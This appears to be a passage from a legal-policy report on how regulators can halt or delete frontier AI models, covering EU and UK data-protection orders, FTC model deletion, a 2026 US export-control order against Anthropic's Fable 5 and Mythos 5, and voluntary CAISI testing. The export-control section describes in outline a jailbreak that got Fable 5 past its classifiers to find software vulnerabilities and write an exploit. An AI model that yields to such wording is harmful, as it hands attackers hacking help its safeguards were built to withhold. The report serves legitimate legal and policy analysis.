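Where a company does have an EU headquarters, the authority of that country takes the lead in cross-border cases. For most large American AI companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Article 66 makes an exception for urgent cases, letting any authority whose residents are affected adopt provisional measures at once, but only for its own territory and for no more than three months. That authority can then ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, for an urgent binding decision. The Board must decide within two weeks. Norway's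 authority used this route in 2023 to extend a national ban on Meta's behavioural advertising to the whole European Economic Area.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f). The president acted alone, and the other members ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The Garante did not need Article 66, because OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time and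 every national authority could act on its own territory.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The company made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Garante had not required OpenAI to delete or retrain any model, and the service had stayed available in other countries.

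The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other breaches, it found that the company had not identified a legal basis for training before starting it. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the fine.

In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court decided the case on the question of which regulator had authority over it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge held that any case without a final decision had to go to Ireland, whatever kind of breach it concerned. The court did not rule on OpenAI's other objections, including one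 disputing that the GDPR applied to it from ChatGPT's launch. As the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

The 2023 ban ended long before the judgment, but Italy would now find it harder to impose a similar one. The judge listed Article 66 as one of the exceptions to Ireland's role as lead regulator, so Italy could still act against ChatGPT in an emergency for up to three months. After that, it would need the Irish regulator or the Board to continue the ban.

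The Garante's order against the Chinese company DeepSeek had no such time limit. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. According to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the authority found this reply wholly insufficient and issued its order the same day, 30 January 2025. The order, published as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), imposes a "definitive" limitation on processing the data of people in Italy, effective as soon as the companies received it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force more than a year later and describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

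The Garante's order covers only processing "within the DeepSeek service". DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian firm could download them and run the model on its own servers without breaching the order. The Garante achieved its aim of stopping the service from sending Italians' data to China, but the model remained available.

### How Ireland halted training on Europeans' posts

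In 2024 the DPC intervened twice against training, first through pressure and then in court. In June it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It issued no order, but it could have followed up with a ban. In August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed within days to suspend the processing, and in September it made the commitment permanent, which ended the case. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers against AI before.

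X's commitment covered posts it had processed between May and August 2024. It did not prevent xAI from training Grok on other data, and xAI released a new version, Grok-2, the same month as the court application. Neither case therefore stopped development of a frontier model.

Meta's pause lasted almost a year. In that time, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, and Meta added clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and output filters. It resumed training in May 2025. A German consumer association sought an injunction to stop it, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused. Hamburg's data-protection authority had begun an urgent procedure under Article 66 to ban the training for German users, but dropped it after the ruling, so the use of Article 66 against AI training remains untested.

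The actions of 2026 have been milder. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning about deepfakes to users of platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which does not oblige anyone to switch off a model. In February the Irish and British regulators each opened an investigation into Grok-generated sexualised images of real people. These investigations could lead to an order but did not themselves restrict the chatbot.

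In March, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted Italy's fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, and the Rome court had just annulled the fine. The Forum also credited regulators with product changes such as opt-outs and age checks. An urgent order, or a credible threat of one, has worked better than a fine because a company that wants to keep its European users will usually change its practices within weeks, while a fine takes years to reach a final judgment.

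### When an authority can order a model's deletion

A ban on future processing does not settle what should happen to a model that a company has already trained on unlawfully obtained data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that an authority may order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It should also consider milder remedies, such as retraining.

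Much depends on whether the model still contains personal data. Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text. The Board treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting the data of people in the training set, by attacking the model or asking it ordinary questions, is insignificant. The authority must judge this from the company's evidence, not its bare assertion. The Board distinguishes three situations.

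| What happened to the unlawfully used data | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| They remain in the model, and the company that trained it uses it | An order to delete the data also prevents their further use; otherwise the authority decides case by case |
| They remain in the model, and another company uses it | The user should have checked how the developer obtained the data, particularly if an authority or court had already found a breach |
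| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if it involves no personal data, so the earlier breach should not affect it |

A developer that broke the law during training can still be fined, but it can keep the model if it proves that the model is anonymous, meaning that no personal data remain in it. This would be difficult to prove for a typical frontier model, which can answer questions about many living people. The rule for other users also gives European businesses a reason to avoid a model, including an open-weight one, after a regulator has found that its developer trained it unlawfully.

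The Opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind courts. The Rome judge described an earlier opinion of the Board as soft law, which is an authoritative guide to interpretation but not a primary source of EU law. No European authority has yet publicly ordered the deletion of a frontier model, so no court has had to rule on whether destroying one could be proportionate. A company would have a strong objection to deletion if personal data made up a tiny share of the training set and a filter could keep them out of the model's answers.

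### How the Digital Omnibus would narrow the grounds

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act is already law. A separate part would amend the GDPR, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on it on 21 October 2026. Their proposed Article 88bis would state that a company may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. In April they had opposed such a clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

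Companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, but regulators have disputed this. Under the current rule, the company's interest must outweigh the interests of the people whose data it uses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the new article as keeping this balancing test, because the article refers to the existing provision that contains the test. The privacy group noyb reads the article as an automatic presumption in favour of AI companies, and argues that the safeguards the governments added would apply anyway. Cornelißen's reading fits the cross-reference better. Even on that reading, an authority would find it harder to argue in court that a training run had no legal basis, which was one of the Garante's main objections to ChatGPT.

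The draft also covers sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in a training set by accident. The company would have to delete any such data it found. If deletion were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A developer could cite this rule as a reason to filter a model's answers instead of deleting the model.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected a narrower definition of personal data. Most training data from the web would therefore remain within the GDPR. Duties to inform people, secure their data and respect their objections would also remain, and an authority could still base an order on a breach of those duties. None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle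 its position in February 2027. Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the governments only after that.

### The UK Information Commissioner

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, including the power to limit or ban processing. The Information Commissioner uses this power by issuing an enforcement notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The company can normally wait until the time for an appeal has passed before it complies, but the Commissioner can require compliance after 24 hours if the matter is urgent and the notice gives reasons. Appeals go to a specialist tribunal. A company that disobeys a notice can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

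The Commissioner does not share cases with a lead authority abroad, so a company cannot move a British case to Ireland by opening an office there. The three-month limit in Article 66 does not apply either. In October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The Commissioner warned in the notice that Snap might have to stop processing data for the chatbot in the UK until it had assessed the risks properly. Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the Commissioner closed the case without an order.

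### The FTC's orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. LawAI lists section 5 among the more promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier AI. When a company has built a model on data obtained by deception, the FTC has required it to delete the model as well as the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The principle is that a company should not keep the benefit of its wrongdoing.

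The standard example is the FTC's case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. A settlement finalized that May required Everalbum to delete the photos it had wrongly kept and any face-recognition models developed with users' photos or videos.

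A frontier model costs far more to build than the models in these earlier cases, so its developer would be much more likely to fight a deletion order. The FTC has obtained most of its deletion orders by settlement, so courts have seldom examined their limits. A contested case before the agency can take a year or more, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. The FTC can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction in the meantime. A company that violates a final order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day it fails to comply can count as a separate violation.

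The FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI under President Trump. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency is still interested in particular harms. In September 2025 it demanded information from OpenAI, Meta, Google and others about chatbots that act as companions to children. But its general reluctance to restrict AI makes an order to delete a leading American model unlikely for now.

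### A dangerous model trained on lawful data

Suppose a developer trains a model on licensed books, computer code and text written by other models, after removing all personal data. In testing, it finds that the model gives reliable help with making a pathogen. A data-protection authority would have no ground under the GDPR to stop the training or order the weights deleted. Once the model is on sale, it will process what users type, but the authority could stop that only if the company handled users' data unlawfully. The authority would have even less basis to stop internal deployment if staff used the model for work that involved no personal data.

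No leading developer is known to train this way. Frontier models learn from huge amounts of web text, and an authority that looked hard enough could probably find some breach. It might then be tempted to use that breach to act against a model it feared for other reasons. Such an order would be vulnerable in court, because the authority would have to show that the order was proportionate to the harm done to people's data. The risk of an epidemic would add little to that argument, and the developer could offer to fix the privacy problem without removing the dangerous ability.

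The FTC has somewhat more room to act, because developers make public promises about safety. If a company told customers that it had tested a model for biological risks and had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, even if all the training data were lawful. If the company disclosed the danger honestly, the FTC would have to argue instead that the release was unfair, which requires a likely substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A court might accept this argument for a product that harms its own users, but counting one user's attack on the general public as consumer injury would be a larger step. The FTC has never used its unfairness power to keep a general-purpose model off the market.

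## The US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every user worldwide. Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed off for 18 days. This is the only publicly known case of a government order taking a frontier model out of use worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement before any court ruled on it, so its legality remains unsettled.

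### Two models and a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

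Anthropic had given an earlier model with a similar name, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations in April. Some accounts confuse it with Mythos 5, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, which uses that name for the April model. The June order covered only the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Fable 5's protections against hacking included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past such safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking one kind of answer, or universal, unlocking a whole class of harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

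Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

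### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

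Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. The requirement took effect immediately and had no end date.

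The two sides describe the hours before the letter differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's science council, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An unnamed official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing. If he is right, the refusal came after about 3:20 p.m., well past the deadline Anthropic's source described.

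Anthropic and the administration also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). According to Lawfare, an official said the administration had asked the company to delay and the company had declined. Both statements could be true if different parts of the government gave Anthropic different answers.

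### How serious the flaw was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The government believed that a trusted partner had shown Fable 5's guardrails could fail, and that the underlying model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

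Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

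More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), they argued that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that Fable 5 therefore did not give attackers the unique help the government claimed.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, but it named the models it used, and outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has released no comparable results. Anthropic's case is weakest against the NSA's review. Its reply is convincing if the NSA meant only that Amazon's technique worked, but not if the NSA meant that an attacker could remove the guardrails altogether, because the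 comparison covers only the few flaws in Amazon's report.

The dispute is partly about what should justify restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) separates two approaches. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's defence assumes this approach. Under the second, a sensitive capability is enough, even if other tools already provide it. The second approach is easier to administer and lets officials act before a new capability spreads irreversibly. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

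Another explanation circulating at the time was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

### How access came back

Anthropic negotiated with the government daily and did not go to court. It also trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own measurements, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

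On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model, because Anthropic could identify every Mythos 5 customer but not every Fable 5 customer.

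Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, the company had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

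### From statute to letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which define what counts as an export and when an exporter needs a licence.

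BIS usually controls exports through a public list, which gives each type of item a classification number and states which destinations require a licence. In January 2025, under President Biden, it created a classification for the weights of advanced models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and would not enforce it, so in June 2026 BIS was enforcing no listed control on Anthropic's models.

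An "is informed" letter allows BIS to act without the list. Under Part 744 of the EAR, BIS can privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence because of who might receive the item or what they might do with it. It does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. Kessler told the House committee that BIS doesn't necessarily consult the State, Defense and Energy departments either, as it does on licence applications. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, frequently as a first step towards a public rule. BIS had never used one to restrict an AI model.

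The order reached people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its office, the EAR treats this as an export to India. The rule applies to any "foreign person", which broadly means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so it covers many researchers on work visas, including those at Anthropic.

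HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the four kinds of transfer that the letter covered:

- sending the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

The third of these is an "in-country transfer" under the EAR. The term does not include transfers between Americans within the United States.

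### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one section of the EAR and one section of the statute. Each supports part of the order, but neither clearly supports all of it.

The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence. Paragraph (b) allows BIS to impose a licence requirement by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence agency, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A tool for finding unknown software flaws would interest such agencies, and the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the concern had a factual basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Access by a Canadian in Toronto is at most an export to Canada, which is not on the list, so BIS would have to argue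 that access anywhere creates a risk of diversion to the listed countries, for instance because accounts are easy to resell.

The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), has no such limit by country. It lets the department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person of a licence requirement. This helps the government, but the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what basis it claimed for skipping it.

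The department could have used § 4817 to control the models worldwide if it had completed the process. Because it hadn't, it had only a power to issue letters aimed at a handful of countries and a broader power whose main precondition it had apparently not met.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American address or payment card doesn't prove citizenship, since millions of foreign nationals live in the United States, and an IP address shows at best where someone is. Business accounts were even harder to check, because one customer may have employees of many nationalities. The order took effect immediately, and serving any foreign user could violate it, so Anthropic's only safe course was to switch the models off for everyone.

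HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify which users are American, a second letter with the same wording would leave the model available to them. The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted as much from how Anthropic had set up its accounts as from the government's legal power.

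### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export controls apply only if something is exported, but when a person in Paris types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply, the model's weights stay on a server. Legal scholars have considered three ways this exchange could count as an export.

| What BIS would be controlling | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
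| The outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information in an answer | Lutnick named the models, not any kind of output |
| Remote access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Export-control law applies most clearly to model weights, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The weights are the technology itself, and giving a copy to a foreign person probably counts as a release. But a control limited to weights would affect few people outside the company's own workforce, and it could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

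A more inventive argument is that some of the models' outputs are controlled technology. The EAR defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a written exchange of such information can count as a release. If BIS controls certain software for carrying out cyberattacks, then instructions for building that software may also be controlled, even if a chatbot wrote them. On this theory, though, most of what Fable 5 produces would not be controlled, since outputs such as recipes and translated letters don't help anyone build a controlled item. Rozenshtein concludes that the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify any controlled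 item that the models were needed to make.

Treating access itself as the export would justify the whole order, but this theory has the least support in earlier practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The House apparently also saw a gap in BIS's authority, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend that authority to remote access.

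The government's best reply is distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of using distillation to extract its models' abilities. If enough questions can transfer much of what a model can do, using a model comes close to obtaining it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering under the EAR. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

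Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay disagree less about the order than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein found a "facially plausible legal framework" for it, but was comparing it with the Pentagon's weaker attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and thought it far from clear that remote use counts as an export. The essay describes the order's legal backing as novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so only the essay could test the particular provisions Lutnick had chosen. The essay has the better argument on remote access, mainly because BIS's own published opinions support it. The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights.

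### The exception for published software

The EAR does not cover published information and software. Under § 734.7, an item is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on redistributing it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this exclusion a plausible argument for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was open to anyone who signed up.

However, the exception fits a hosted model poorly. Anthropic had made a service publicly available, but it had kept the weights secret, and customers could not copy the model or pass it on. It is hard to argue both that users never received the software and that the company had published it to them.

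The exception is much stronger for open weights. Once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, the weights are generally outside the EAR, so an "is informed" letter would not cover them. BIS would have to send the developer a letter before the upload. The developer could then object under the First Amendment that the government was blocking a publication. Cryptographers made similar arguments in the 1990s against export controls on encryption code. No court has considered these arguments for model weights.

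### Little room for a judge

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread its powers can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and a court will decide for itself what the statute means. ECRA removes that option for most of what the department does under it, because Section 4821 exempts those actions from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review.

A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the order violates the Constitution, for instance because it restricts speech or denies due process, or that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly beyond any power Congress gave it. Proving an *ultra vires* claim is much harder than showing that the department misread the statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this standard to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that challenged its place on BIS's export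 blacklist by arguing that ECRA did not allow listing over human-rights abuses. The court found no clear breach of the statute and refused to suspend the listing.

This makes an order like the one against Anthropic harder to overturn. A judge who had to choose the best reading of "release" would probably have ruled for the company on remote access. Under the tougher standard, the same judge could doubt the government's reading and still let the order stand. The challenger's best argument would be § 4817, because skipping a procedure that Congress required is a clearer error than stretching a definition.

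### What refusal would have cost

Anthropic would have taken a large risk by leaving the models on while it disputed the order. Under ECRA, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties, which do not require intent, can reach $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS counted each foreign user as one violation, a million foreign users would expose a company to $300 billion in civil penalties. A court would probably not uphold such a sum, but the statutory limit does little to constrain the government when a service has many users.

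Actual penalties are smaller but growing. The bureau's head told Congress it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Recent cases include a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for illegally exporting chip-design software. BIS can also bar a company from exporting anything covered by its rules, which could do more damage than a fine to a business with customers, staff and data centres in many countries.

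### The Legion lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases. Its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the court to set the order aside. TechRadar's *Way out of line* reports that Legion argued no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed the order went beyond what ECRA authorizes.

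Legion dropped the case in July, after the controls had ended. One of its lawyers said the case was never only about Legion and that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The firm represented Legion and is therefore partisan, but the legal gap is real, because courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and that end too quickly to be litigated. Because Legion withdrew, no judge considered whether the exception applied.

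### What the order could not reach

No export occurs when only US persons use a model in the United States. If a developer admitted only citizens and permanent residents and could prove it, BIS could not use a letter like Lutnick's to stop the service, however dangerous the model. For example, an American planning to attack a domestic power grid would keep access. The same limit applies to internal deployment, so after 12 June Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using both models, while their foreign colleagues needed a licence.

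Training would be harder for BIS to block, because a company that runs a computation on its own chips in Texas sends nothing abroad. BIS could require a licence before foreign employees handle the partly trained weights or controlled technical information about them. Since many of the leading researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, this could slow a run considerably, but the company could continue with its remaining staff. If the developer wanted to train in a data centre overseas, or copy the finished weights to one, BIS would have a stronger claim, because the weights would cross a border. Its controls on chips, which it extended to remote use in a November 2026 rule, are a separate matter.

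These limits follow from ECRA's purpose. Congress wrote the statute to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and it gives BIS no authority to judge whether a product is safe for Americans. The order worked as a safety recall only because Anthropic could not separate the users covered by the order from other users.

### The threat since June

No second "is informed" letter against an AI model has become public. BIS does not announce these letters, so it may have sent others, but one that shut down a widely used model would be hard to hide. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June after a government request, but there is no public sign of an export order.

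Officials have nonetheless made clear they might use the power again. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow Executive Order 14409. That executive order had set up voluntary testing ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Michael went further in October, agreeing that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and citing the June export-control order as proof that the government would act.

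Five U.S. senators (2026) asked the administration in August which legal authorities it intended to use for such restrictions, and what chance a company would have to present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked what authority officials have to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of an export control. The legal theory behind such a demand is doubtful, but a developer deciding whether to refuse has to consider that it could receive an order the same afternoon.

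## Voluntary pre-release testing in the United States

No federal statute requires an American developer to let the government test a frontier model before release, or to wait for the result. Yet OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days in the summer of 2026 because officials asked it to. The request came less than two weeks after the export-control order that shut down Anthropic's models. By then the government had been building a system of voluntary testing for almost two years.

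### What the CAISI agreements provide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the renegotiated agreements "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and usually creates no duty a court would enforce.

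The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after public release. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can see what the model can do if its safeguards fail. Some testing can take place in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

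A bad test result has no binding consequences. NIST describes the results as supporting "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI has no statutory power to delay a release or require a repair. A company could launch a model the day after learning that it helps attackers break into water systems.

A bad test result could still have indirect effects, because officials elsewhere in government may learn of it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau BIS, has said that analysing models is CAISI's job, and both bodies belong to the Commerce Department. A developer that submits a model for testing may therefore give the government evidence for an order against it, so a cautious company has some reason to share less.

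Publicity puts little pressure on developers. The earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). If it does, customers would have no way of knowing that a model had done badly.

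### Executive Order 14409

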